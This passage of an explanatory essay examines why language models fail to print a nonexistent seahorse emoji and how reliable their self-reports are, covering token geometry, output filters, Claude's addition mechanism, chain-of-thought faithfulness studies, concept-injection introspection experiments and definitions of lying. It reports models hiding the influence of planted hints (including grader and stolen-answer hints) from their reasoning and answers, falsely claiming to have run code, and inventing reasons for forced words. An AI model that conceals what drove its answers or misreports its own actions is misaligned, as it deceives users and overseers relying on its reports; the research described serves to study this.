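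Thirteen of the translation models, all from one collection by a group in Helsinki, had at least one token that could never score highest. None of the language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT, had any. Most of the affected tokens were single characters or garbled strings. Only two were recognisable word stems, "erecti" and the beginning of a Russian word for "preliminary", and the tokenizer rarely used either. The models could still write those words with other tokens.

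Such cases become less likely as hidden states get longer, because each row then has more directions in which it can extend beyond the others. With 10,000 tokens and random rows, Grivas and colleagues expected no such cases once a hidden state had more than about 30 numbers. GPT-OSS-120B has 201,088 tokens and 2,880 numbers per hidden state. The problem is therefore unlikely in a large model, but it can't be ruled out because trained rows are not random.

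The geometry of the output layer is a poor explanation for why models fail to produce " SolidGoldMagikarp". A hidden state that would select an under-trained token may well exist, but nothing in training pushed the model to learn to produce that state. Grivas and colleagues note that some tokens may be very hard to produce even though the output layer allows them.

### Control tokens

A model's vocabulary also contains control tokens, which mark the start of a text, the end of a reply or a request to use a tool. Models can explain what these tokens do, but the tokens normally do not appear on the screen.

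Training alone can keep a control token out of a model's output. AI21's model Jamba has a token that marks the start of a text. Jamba received this token as input throughout training but was never trained to predict it, because nothing comes before it. Land and Bartolo found that even with prompts designed to make Jamba repeat the token, the model gave it a probability of only about one in 100 million.

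Software can also block a token by setting its logit to minus infinity just before the softmax, which then divides the token's probability among the others, as it does when a token is missing. The layers have already run by then, so the block doesn't change the hidden state. The model could detect something unusual only from the token that appears next in the text.

These barriers sometimes fail. Mistral's large commercial model occasionally printed control tokens when asked to repeat unusual strings. In GPT-4o, one rare Chinese character appeared to trigger the token that ends a text, so a user would see the reply stop without explanation.

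If the tokenizer splits a control token's visible spelling into ordinary tokens, a model can write that spelling without producing the control token itself. The text looks the same to a reader but does not work as a control token, so asking a model to print it is a bad test of whether the model can produce the token.

### Names stopped by a filter

In late 2024, ChatGPT could not complete a reply containing the name "David Mayer". A filter outside the model cut the reply off, and an error message appeared. The name consists of common letters and words, and nothing about its tokens or the model's output layer made it hard to write.

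A filter of this kind is a separate program that checks the text before or while the user receives it. The model may have produced the whole name correctly. Unless the service tells the model about the filter, the model's input contains no record of the rule that stopped the reply. If a user asks what went wrong, the model might mention privacy, a legal dispute or a technical fault. Any of these could be true, but the model would be guessing.

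Repeating the question in the same chat can't reveal the cause, because the same filter applies to the explanation. Developers could find the cause by running the same model without the filter, or by comparing the model's raw output with what reached the user. If the raw output contains the full name, the model can produce it.

### How the seahorse emoji compares

The seahorse emoji is the only case here in which no correct output exists. An under-trained token represents a real string that the model can often handle when it is split into other tokens, and a filtered name appears in the output once someone removes the filter.

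The model is also most likely to detect its mistake in this case, because both the request and the wrong emoji consist of familiar tokens. Experiments and transcripts support the detection entries for the seahorse and for under-trained tokens. The other detection entries are inferred from how each case works, and nobody appears to have tested them.

| String | Code point? | Token? | Trained? | Where production fails | Can the model detect it? |
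|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji | No | No | No | "Seahorse" has no link to any character | Often, once the wrong emoji is in the text |
| Laughing emoji in Llama 2 | Yes | Only for its bytes | Yes, as bytes | It need not fail | Not applicable |
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-3 | Yes, for each character | Yes | Hardly | In reading and in writing | Often not |
| "erecti" in a translation model | Yes, for each letter | Yes | Rarely | The output layer can't rank it first | Possibly, from the token printed instead |
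| Start marker in Jamba | Only for its written form | Yes | Only as input | The model learned never to predict it | Possibly, from the token printed instead |
| "David Mayer" in ChatGPT | Yes, for each letter | Yes | Yes | In a filter outside the model | No, unless someone tells it |

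## Where do a model's explanations of itself come from?

People who want to know whether a model can print a character usually ask it. If the model answers "Yes, I can print a seahorse emoji", it implies that Unicode has a seahorse emoji, which anyone can check. The answer is also a self-report, because it describes what the model can do.

The claim about Unicode can be true when the claim about the model is false. A model trained before Unicode 18.0, for example, may have no link between the word "pickle" and the new pickle emoji. For most emoji, though, a character that exists is one the model can print, so the first claim is a good basis for guessing the second:

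P(I can print it) = P(it exists) × P(I have learned it, if it exists)

The earlier illustrative calculation gave the seahorse emoji a 95% chance of existing before taking the missing character into account. If a model can print 98% of the emoji that exist, the chance that it can print this one is 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%. The model can do this calculation without examining itself, and a person who knew a little about emoji and language models would get the same result.

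### Why the model cannot look up the answer

Language models act as if they can output anything they can describe, which Spicker calls the vocabulary completeness assumption. The assumption is usually correct, so it rarely causes visible errors.

The model can't check the assumption against a list of tokens. The output layer scores every token, but only the one the software picks goes back into the model as input. Later steps can use hidden states from earlier ones, but not the list of scores.

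A model can directly test whether it can produce a character by printing it and reading the result, but by then the user has usually seen it too. A reasoning model writes working text before its reply, so it can try the character there first. One user reported that GPT-5 reasoned for almost two minutes before correctly answering that no seahorse emoji exists, although it is unclear whether it tried to print one during that time.

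Spicker concludes that asking a model whether it "has" a word or symbol is a poor way to find out, because models also deny things they can produce. Reddit users reported that models rejected "ununderstandable" as a word, although it follows the same rule as "uncomfortable". A model that writes "'ununderstandable' is not a word" has produced the word in doing so. Spicker could not verify all of these reports.

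Spicker proposes giving models a description of their own vocabulary to consult while writing. This could be misleading for emoji, because a model can spell many emoji that are not in its vocabulary and may never use some that are. A list of Unicode characters would answer the seahorse question better, and a model with web search can already find one.

### What an answer can draw on

Without such a list, the model has to build a self-report from other material. Some of it is training text about AI systems, including articles about chatbots and sample post-training conversations in which an assistant describes itself. This text may describe a different model. After the autumn of 2025, a new model could learn from web pages to explain the seahorse failure well, whether or not it still made the error itself.

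Training text also contains many explanations that people give for their own behaviour. After printing five wrong emoji, Qwen3 Max wrote that it was joking, which people often say after a blunder. Kimi K2.5 blamed its mistake on a mix-up between a proposal and an approval. A person who had made the same mistake would probably give the same explanation, so the model could have written it without any information about the cause.

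The company that runs a chat service usually places a system prompt before the user's first message. This text may state the model's name, the date and the tools it can use. A model can repeat these facts accurately, but it can't correct the company's mistakes or fill in what the prompt leaves out, such as the filter that stopped ChatGPT from completing the name "David Mayer".

The conversation is the best source for claims about what the model has written, because the text is there. This is how a model can detect that it printed a horse emoji. Even so, models sometimes get this wrong. Hruss found that Claude Opus 5 consistently attributed unrelated text it had produced to the user's prompt.

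Finally, a self-report could depend on the model's hidden states. Some experiments, covered in the next section, suggest that this happens in limited cases. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) starts from the more common case, in which explanations sound plausible but may be unrelated to the computation behind the answer, and examines whether training could make them accurate.

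A model's claims about its own actions come from the same sources. A model with no tool for running code can still write "I ran the program and it printed 17", because people who post a result on a programming forum have usually run the program. The sentence is a likely continuation whether or not the program ran, so a reader would need other evidence, such as a record of the tool's output, to know whether it did.

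### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The clearest example of a model's explanation differing from its mechanism is a simple sum. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When asked how it got that, the model said it had used the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

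The researchers traced the computation and found something else. One path through the layers estimated the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". Another worked out the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The two ran in parallel and came together at the end. (A more detailed trace also showed a path of intermediate precision.)

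A rough estimate and a last digit are enough to determine the sum because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, only 95 remains. The model doesn't have to carry a 1, since the estimate already covers the whole sum. If the estimate were instead 80 to 89, the answer would be 85, which is ten too low.

Individual neurons, the small units inside a layer, are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated tasks. To trace these paths, the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million features. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise, and only a few hundred are active at any token. To find out what the arithmetic features do, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active.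 A feature for sums of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and one for a pair of last digits appears as a regular grid.

The researchers then calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer "95". They removed the weak links and grouped similar features by hand. The resulting diagram describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about how Claude itself works.

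To test the hypothesis, Anthropic's researchers suppressed groups of features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the last-digit path failed but the estimate stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92, so there is reason to be cautious about the exact numbers.

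In the school method, the tens digit depends on the carry, so disrupting the ones should also disrupt the tens. The estimate survived, which is evidence against carrying. A sharper test would force the last-digit path to give 3, as if the ones had been 1 and 2. The school method would then have no 1 to carry and would produce 83, while combining an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 3 would produce 93.

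The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text where nobody would describe an addition, such as just before the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, here 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. Claude seems to have learned this step because it helps predict many kinds of text, not only worked sums.

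According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model's explanation of addition doesn't match its method because the model learned the two separately. Training adjusted the layers until they gave correct sums, without producing any description of the method. The model learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, and people describe carrying the 1.

"How did you get that?" can also be read as a request to justify the answer, and the reply does justify it, because anyone who follows its steps will get 95. As a description of the model's computation, the reply is only partly accurate. The model did combine the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit, but the researchers found neither the carry nor the right-to-left sequence of steps that the reply describes. They traced the computation again within the longer conversation and found the same features, so the model had not switched to the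 school method there.

The evidence comes from one addition problem in one model. The substitute network reproduces Claude's internal activity imperfectly, and the method gave useful insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Lindsey and colleagues present such cases as proof that a mechanism exists, and they do not estimate how often the model's explanations are wrong.

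### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Claude gave its explanation after answering. Reasoning models write out their steps first, and the steps become input for the final answer, which might make them more reliable than an explanation given afterward. In its plain-language summary of the tracing work, Anthropic asks whether such steps show how the model reached its answer or are a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached.

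Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested this on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints that pointed to a wrong option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as an influence and checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged it.

Young checked this in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second began with a search for telltale words, such as "professor", and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Three other models then voted on the cases without a match.

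| Content of the hint | Answers changed to match | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by word search and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
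| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. For example, two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

The two methods disagree most about the hint that gives a professor's opinion. A text that mentions this opinion and then argues for the same option for other reasons would pass the word search, but Claude might decide that the argument did not depend on the hint. The overall rate therefore depends on what counts as an acknowledgement, and it rises to 82.6% with the word search and vote.

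Young ran each question without a hint only once per model, so some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint. If 6% of answers would change on any second attempt, and a third of those happened to match the hint, that would account for about 120 cases per type of hint. Those would be about 4% of the 3,232 cases with the stolen answer, but 18% of the 650 cases with the earlier conversation. Removing them from the latter could raise its acknowledgement rate from 35.5% to about 44%, which would still be the lowest of the five.

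That hint is false, because no earlier conversation took place. But a chat model normally has no record of other conversations, so it has to judge the claim from the text in front of it. In about 11% of attempts, the models switched to the answer they had supposedly given before, and in most of those cases they did not cite the hint as the cause in their reasoning.

If a model's reasoning does not mention a hint, that is still some evidence that the hint did not affect the answer. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that the hint did or did not affect the answer, and assumes that models never mention a hint that had no effect. If models fail to mention 30% of the hints that do affect their answers, the lack of a mention lowers the probability that the hint had an effect from 50% to about 23%. For the supposed earlier answer, which models fail to mention about 65% of the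 time when it affects them, the probability falls only to about 39%.

Models mentioned the hint far less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. A rougher word search found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. A simpler possibility is that the final answers leave out most of the reasoning because the instructions asked only for one option. Either way, a user who sees only the answer would rarely learn about the hint.

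Young knew what to look for because the hints were planted. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for influences that nobody planted. A language model suggests concepts that might affect the tested model's decision and writes versions of the input that differ in one of those concepts. If the tested model changes its decision and its reasoning doesn't cite the concept as a justification, the paper calls the influence an "unverbalized bias". This kind of search can only find influences that the language model suggests.

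### How people explain their own choices

People also give reasons that did not affect their choices. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling more than we can know* that people often cannot observe the causes of their own judgments. When asked for a reason, they rely on a general theory of what would plausibly lead someone to act that way. For example, a shopper who took the nearest jar of jam might sincerely say it looked the tastiest.

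*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites this research as a warning about language models, along with experiments in which researchers secretly altered the outcome of people's choices and the participants gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made. It concludes that a model that gives a plausible reason for its decision deserves credit for writing the reason, but not for identifying what caused the decision. Readers cannot judge from an explanation's quality whether it identifies the cause, since they have sometimes rated models' explanations above those written by people.

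The school method that Claude described is a theory of this kind, but about people. When a person guesses how they added two numbers, they draw on knowledge of how people are taught to add. Because they were taught that way themselves, their guess is often right even if they observed nothing of how they did it. Claude drew on the same knowledge, but it had learned to add in a different way. General knowledge about people is therefore a worse guide to a model's behaviour than to a person's.

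The comparison also fails because people can remember some of what happened while they were deciding. A shopper may recall comparing two labels or being in a hurry. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* notes that people's verbal reports can be useful data, under certain assumptions about how they arise. Claude had written nothing before "95" that it could reread. Its hidden states from that step were still available to later layers, but its explanation does not match the computation done at that step.

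On the other hand, a model's explanation is much easier to check than a person's. Researchers can give a model the same question with and without a hint, and the model won't remember the first attempt when it makes the second. A person who has answered a question can't return to the state they were in before it. Researchers can also suppress part of the model's computation and see whether the answer changes.

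### A correct explanation followed by the error

In an online discussion of the seahorse failure, one user described asking ChatGPT why language models think the emoji exists. ChatGPT gave a fairly sensible answer, including that models learn from text by people who believe the emoji exists. It then claimed, as a "fun fact", that Unicode does have a seahorse emoji, and printed wrong characters in the usual way.

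This is an anecdote without a transcript, and nobody knows how often it happens, but it fits the way models produce text. ChatGPT could write the explanation from what it had learned about language models in general, just as it could explain a fault in a car. The explanation then became part of its input, which should have made a correct "no" more likely but did not force the following sentences to agree with it. The words "fun fact" are usually followed by something surprising about the topic, and the false belief supplied it.

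ChatGPT's explanation of the error did not correct its next claim. A person who has measured the two lines in an optical illusion still sees them as unequal, but can remember the measurement and answer that they are the same length. For ChatGPT's explanation to prevent the error, it would have had to lower the score of the tokens that assert the emoji's existence, and a model that can describe the failure may not have learned that connection.

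## Can a model observe any of its own internal states?

A self-report counts as introspection only if the internal state it describes caused the report and an outside observer with the same text could not have guessed the report's content. A claim such as "I can print a dolphin emoji" does not count if the model only infers it from what it has learned about Unicode.

A fluent self-report is weak evidence that a model can observe its own states, because the model can learn to write one from training text. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that the philosopher Robert Long assumed for this reason that current self-reports are unreliable. Even a correct report may not come from self-observation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer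 because its developers trained it to, without inspecting its own structure.

Jack Lindsey, who also worked on Anthropic's study of how Claude adds numbers, sets two further conditions. First, the state has to influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. A model that has mentioned bread in three sentences can read them and conclude that it is preoccupied with bread. Second, the model must register something about the state before reporting it. If researchers stimulate the concept "love" while a model completes the sentence "I am thinking about", the model may write "love" because that has become the most likely next word.

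These conditions are hard to test in ordinary use because the text and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) together determine its hidden states, so the same text always produces the same states in a given model. Researchers therefore either compare the model with an outside observer or change the hidden states directly without changing the text.

### Predicting its own behaviour

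In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues asked a model how it would behave in hypothetical situations. They trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour to answer the same questions about the first model. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it used information the records did not contain.

The models needed extra training to do this, and they still struggled when a prediction required reasoning over a long output, such as a story. They may also have simply simulated their own responses and reported the results. Binder and colleagues acknowledged this simpler explanation, and Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point it out in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. A person can find out whether they would laugh at a joke by reading it, without observing how their sense of humour works. Similarly, a model that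 could simulate its response to a request for a seahorse emoji might work out that the response would end in a horse, without observing the hidden state that leads to that output.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), by Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald, tested 21 open models without training them to predict their own behaviour. Knowledge of language suits this test because researchers can measure it without asking the model, for example by checking whether it gives "The keys are here" a higher probability than "The keys is here".

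If someone asks the model which of two sentences is better, it will probably choose the one it ranks higher. But almost any other model would choose that sentence too, so this agreement is not evidence of introspection. A more informative test uses pairs of sentences that two similar models rank differently. If a model can observe its own preference, its answer should match its own ranking rather than the other model's. The three researchers found no such privileged access.

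### Injecting a concept

Lindsey changed Claude's hidden state directly. For each of 50 words, he recorded the hidden state just before Claude answered a request to talk about that word, then subtracted the average for other words. The result is a list of numbers that represents the word's concept. Adding it to the hidden state in another conversation activates the concept even though the text does not mention it.

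Lindsey told the model that he could inject "thoughts" in this way, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A reply counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. The web version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports no false alarms from the released Claude models in 100 trials without an injection.

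The true false-alarm rate could still be slightly above zero. A model with a rate of 3% would produce none in 100 trials about 5% of the time, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Suppose a model detects 20% of injections, raises a false alarm in 3% of the other trials, and half of all trials contain an injection. The probability that there was one is then

after a "yes": 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03) ≈ 87%

after a "no": 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.97) ≈ 45%

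A "yes" is therefore good evidence of an injection, but a "no" barely changes the original 50%.

An injected concept also makes a model more likely to write about that concept, so the model might claim to detect it only as a way to mention it. To test this, Lindsey ran another version in which he invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials. Results were much worse when he only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment. Injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

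Even in successful trials, the evidence supports only the claim that Claude detected the injected concept and named it. Claude also described one injected thought as "overly intense", but Lindsey warns that it may have made up such details.

### Two attempts on the same open model

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot access Claude's hidden states, so they test open models. One independent researcher repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, and found no successes in 400 injections. At low injection strengths, the model wrote normal text without mentioning the concept. At high strengths, it repeated the concept in nonsensical sentences. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability depends on Anthropic's post-training.

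*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested the same model and did find detection. In its coherent replies to injections, Llama claimed to detect one 4.3% to 31.7% of the time, depending on the layer, and named the right concept 0.7% to 12.9% of the time. It raised no false alarms in 50 trials, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of around 5%. The lowest detection rates are therefore weak evidence of detection, but the highest are well above 5%.

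Differences in design could explain much of the disagreement. The failed attempt used only two concepts, "love" and writing in capital letters, while Lederman and Mahowald used 821. The failed attempt also injected concepts only in the second half of the model, because that had worked best in Claude, but detection in Llama was highest when the injection came in the first third. Finally, it used a compressed version of the model, which might have disturbed the hidden states. Llama can probably detect some injections, but an experiment with the wrong settings can easily miss this.

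### Does an injection just make "yes" more likely?

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this in small open models by injecting concepts while asking questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Stronger injections increased the general bias towards "yes" but did not make the models better at detecting the injection. Larger models may behave differently, as Lindsey ran a similar check on Claude and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions.

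*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) used a different design. Pearson-Vogel is Theia Vogel, who analysed the seahorse failure in 2025. The researchers injected a concept into Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, which included a reply they had written in advance. They then switched the injection off and asked the model about it. Any trace of the injection therefore had to come from results the model had stored while processing the first part.

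When the researchers asked a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a document that explains how a model could access its earlier states and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. Without an injection, adding the document raised the probability only from 0.2% to 0.8%.

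Questions with an obvious answer are a weak control, because their probabilities can hide a general push. If "yes" and "no" are the only answers and *g* is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*g*))

A rise from 0.8% to 39.9% means that *g* increased by about 4.4. The same increase would raise a "yes" probability of 0.001% to only about 0.08%, which is easy to miss, but it would raise a probability of 50% to about 99%.

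The best controls are therefore questions with no clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The average probability of "yes" for these was about 50%, and injection changed it by at most 8 percentage points. This is strong evidence against a general push toward "yes", unless many of the individual probabilities were close to 0% or 100%.

However, injection also raised the probability of "yes" on questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. With some prompts, this increase was larger than the one for the question about injection. An injection may therefore still push the model towards "yes" on confusing questions.

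In online comments, Vogel answered a critic who had seen signs of noise in a similar experiment. The critic had left the injection on while the model answered, which itself adds noise. Vogel also described a prompt that gave the wrong location for the injection. With that prompt, the model's probability of "yes" started higher, at 3%, but the injection shifted the logits only half as much. If the injection merely added noise, a wrong description of its location should not reduce the effect.

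A result in the paper weakens this argument. Some prompts falsely told the model that the researchers had retrained its weights. With the explanatory document, the model's accuracy was 84% under this false description and 70% under the true one (accuracy is the average of the rates of correct answers on trials with and without an injection). The location of a change is not the same as its type, but the model evidently did not need an accurate description to detect the injection.

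The researchers also tested whether the model could pick the concept from a numbered list of nine, where a push towards "yes" could not explain correct answers. With the best prompt, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept. Identifying one of nine equally likely options takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, so this is roughly like narrowing nine options down to three. The model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread".

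These choices come from a logit-lens reading near the end of the model; the signal was weaker in the final output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also accept that the injected concept could persist in the stored results and affect the choice without the model detecting the injection.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Uzay Macar and colleagues, provides another argument against a simple push towards "yes". Let *d* be a direction in the hidden state that favours "yes", and let *a* and *b* represent two concepts. Injecting their difference changes the "yes" score in proportion to

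*d* · (*a* − *b*) = −*d* · (*b* − *a*)

In Google's Gemma 3 27B, both *a* − *b* and *b* − *a* led to detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model detected well on their own. A single direction cannot explain this, because if *a* − *b* pushes the model towards "yes" along that direction, *b* − *a* must push it away.

### What the model detects

A model can detect an injection and still name the wrong concept. Lederman and Mahowald collected 4,733 wrong names from Qwen3-235B, and 74.8% of them were "apple". The wrong names were mostly common, concrete words, whereas a model with some access to the injected concept should have guessed words related to it. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply, detection barely changed, but the model mentioned the right concept less often. They conclude that models detect that something is unusual without reliably registering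 what it is. If so, the name is partly a guess, like the code point a model gives for the seahorse emoji.

Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish a change to their hidden states from an unusual prompt. In some trials, they injected nothing and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B frequently reported these trials as injections. Even when the researchers gave them a third option for manipulated text, the models could not reliably tell it from an injection. Their reports may therefore reflect a general response to unusual situations.

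The models may still be able to observe their hidden states. A person can notice feeling dizzy without knowing whether illness or a spinning chair caused it. Singh and colleagues agree that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. They mainly argue that a correct report is not enough to establish monitoring. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a hidden state became unusually large. That report would meet both conditions at the start of this section, but the rule would not represent anything about the state it reports.

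Macar and colleagues found a more complex process in Gemma. Some features in its later layers promote the answer "no" by default, and features in earlier layers suppress them when a concept is injected. Different concepts activate different earlier features, but these suppress a common set of later ones.

Gemma learned to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one during post-training. Before that, it claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials of either kind. Afterwards it raised no false alarms but missed most injections. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Some of the model's "no" answers therefore come from a trained habit of denying internal states, even when information about the injection is present.

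### Which states a model can put into words

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which looks for internal representations a model can report. The title refers to the theory that a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while the rest stays automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts a plan for a shopping trip, which a person can describe, with the brain's constant adjustments to posture.

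Their tool is the Jacobian lens, the J-Lens mentioned earlier. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens estimates how a hidden state affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. Suppose that strengthening a direction by 0.1 raises the later logit of "seahorse" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another. The effects per unit are 3 and 1, which average 2. A large average means that the model is ready to use the word, even if it does not do so in a particular text.

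Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) relate the work to neuroscience in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and say that these representations appear in a band of middle layers. If most processing lies outside the J-space, that could explain why Claude gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59. The failed replication described earlier is a reason for some caution about the tool.

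A model can put a concept into words without observing its own state. For example, "seahorse" and "emoji" could both be ready for use in a reply while nothing in the model represents the missing link between them. Researchers could use the lens to check whether words such as "missing" or "unavailable" also become more active before the model prints the wrong animal.

### Could a model tell that no character fits?

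The injection experiments do not answer this question because they test whether a model can detect an added concept, such as bread. With the seahorse emoji, the model would have to detect that something is missing.

The model can't detect whether an emoji is in its vocabulary by checking the output layer before it produces a token. In the toy model described earlier, adding a seahorse emoji to the vocabulary didn't change the hidden state, so any report based on that state would stay the same.

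A model could still learn an indirect signal. Its layers may link the dolphin strongly to one character but the seahorse only weakly to several. Later layers could respond to this difference, much as small Gemma models respond differently to familiar and unfamiliar names.

Lindsey's closest experiment concerns words that have already appeared. He forced Claude to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. But when Lindsey injected the concept "bread" into the hidden states before the forced word, Claude more often said it had meant the word, and in the published examples it invented a reason. Injecting the concept after the word had no similar effect. Claude's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier states and not only on the text.

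A similar experiment could show how a model recognises that a horse emoji is wrong. Researchers would inject the concept "horse" just before the emoji appears. If the model then accepted the horse, it would probably be comparing the emoji with an earlier internal state. If it still rejected the horse, it could be comparing the emoji with the word "seahorse" in the request.

To test whether a model can detect that it can't produce an emoji before it prints anything, researchers could temporarily break the link to an emoji that does exist. They would find the features that lead an open model from "dolphin" to the dolphin emoji and suppress them until the model prints something else. In a new trial with the same features suppressed, they would ask whether it can print a dolphin emoji and require a one-word answer. The prompt would be the same with and without the suppression, so an outside observer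 could not tell from reading it whether the features were suppressed.

The researchers would also need trials in which they suppress the link for another animal, such as the crab. The possible explanations predict different answers to the question about the dolphin:

| Suppressed link | If the model detects the missing link | If it relies on learned facts | If suppression just makes "no" more likely |
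|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dolphin | No | Yes | More often no |
| Crab | Yes | Yes | More often no |

For example, if the model answered "no" in 30% of trials with the dolphin link suppressed and 28% with the crab link suppressed, the difference would be too small to suggest that it had detected the missing link. A result of 30% against 2% would be good evidence that it had.

The suppression might also remove the model's knowledge that the dolphin emoji exists. Researchers should therefore ask the model separately whether Unicode contains a dolphin emoji, and use only suppression settings where it still answers "yes". If a model passed this test, they could ask it whether it can print a seahorse emoji. That answer would be harder to interpret in newer models, which may have learned about the seahorse failure from the web.

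## Is the model lying?

A reply that announces a seahorse emoji, prints a horse and then claims to have checked the official Unicode list can look like a lie. Whether its false statements are lies depends on what the model held to be true when it produced them, and on how one defines lying.

### What counts as a lie

Philosophers do not agree on a single definition of lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the most widely accepted one: you lie when you make a statement to another person, believe the statement is false, and intend that person to believe it is true.

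This definition does not require the statement to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's short story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade is in fact in the cemetery. By the traditional definition, the prisoner lied even though he accidentally told the truth. Someone who sincerely repeats a false claim is wrong but does not lie. Some philosophers reject the verdict on the prisoner and add falsity as a condition.

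Philosophers also disagree about how much disbelief a lie requires. Thomas Carson requires only that the speaker either does not believe the statement or thinks it is probably false. Roy Sorensen's definition is even broader: "Lying is just asserting what one does not believe."

The largest dispute is about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Carson describes a student who tells a dean that he did not cheat in an exam. The student knows that the dean will not believe him but punishes only those who confess. Carson counts this as a lie, because the student vouches for a statement he knows to be false. Critics reply that the student does intend to deceive, or that he cannot vouch for anything to a listener who he knows won't believe him. *Lying and Deception*, a philosophy paper on this dispute, considers the compromise that even if some lies involve no intention to deceive, the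 standard definition, which requires one, may capture the kind that interests philosophers most.

There are at least three ways to make a false statement without lying. An honest error is a false statement that the speaker believes. A confabulation is a false account in which the speaker fills a gap in their knowledge with a plausible story, without intending to deceive. Bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt explains that lies misrepresent the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them, while bullshit misrepresents what the speaker is up to. This means that a statement can be bullshit even if it is true.

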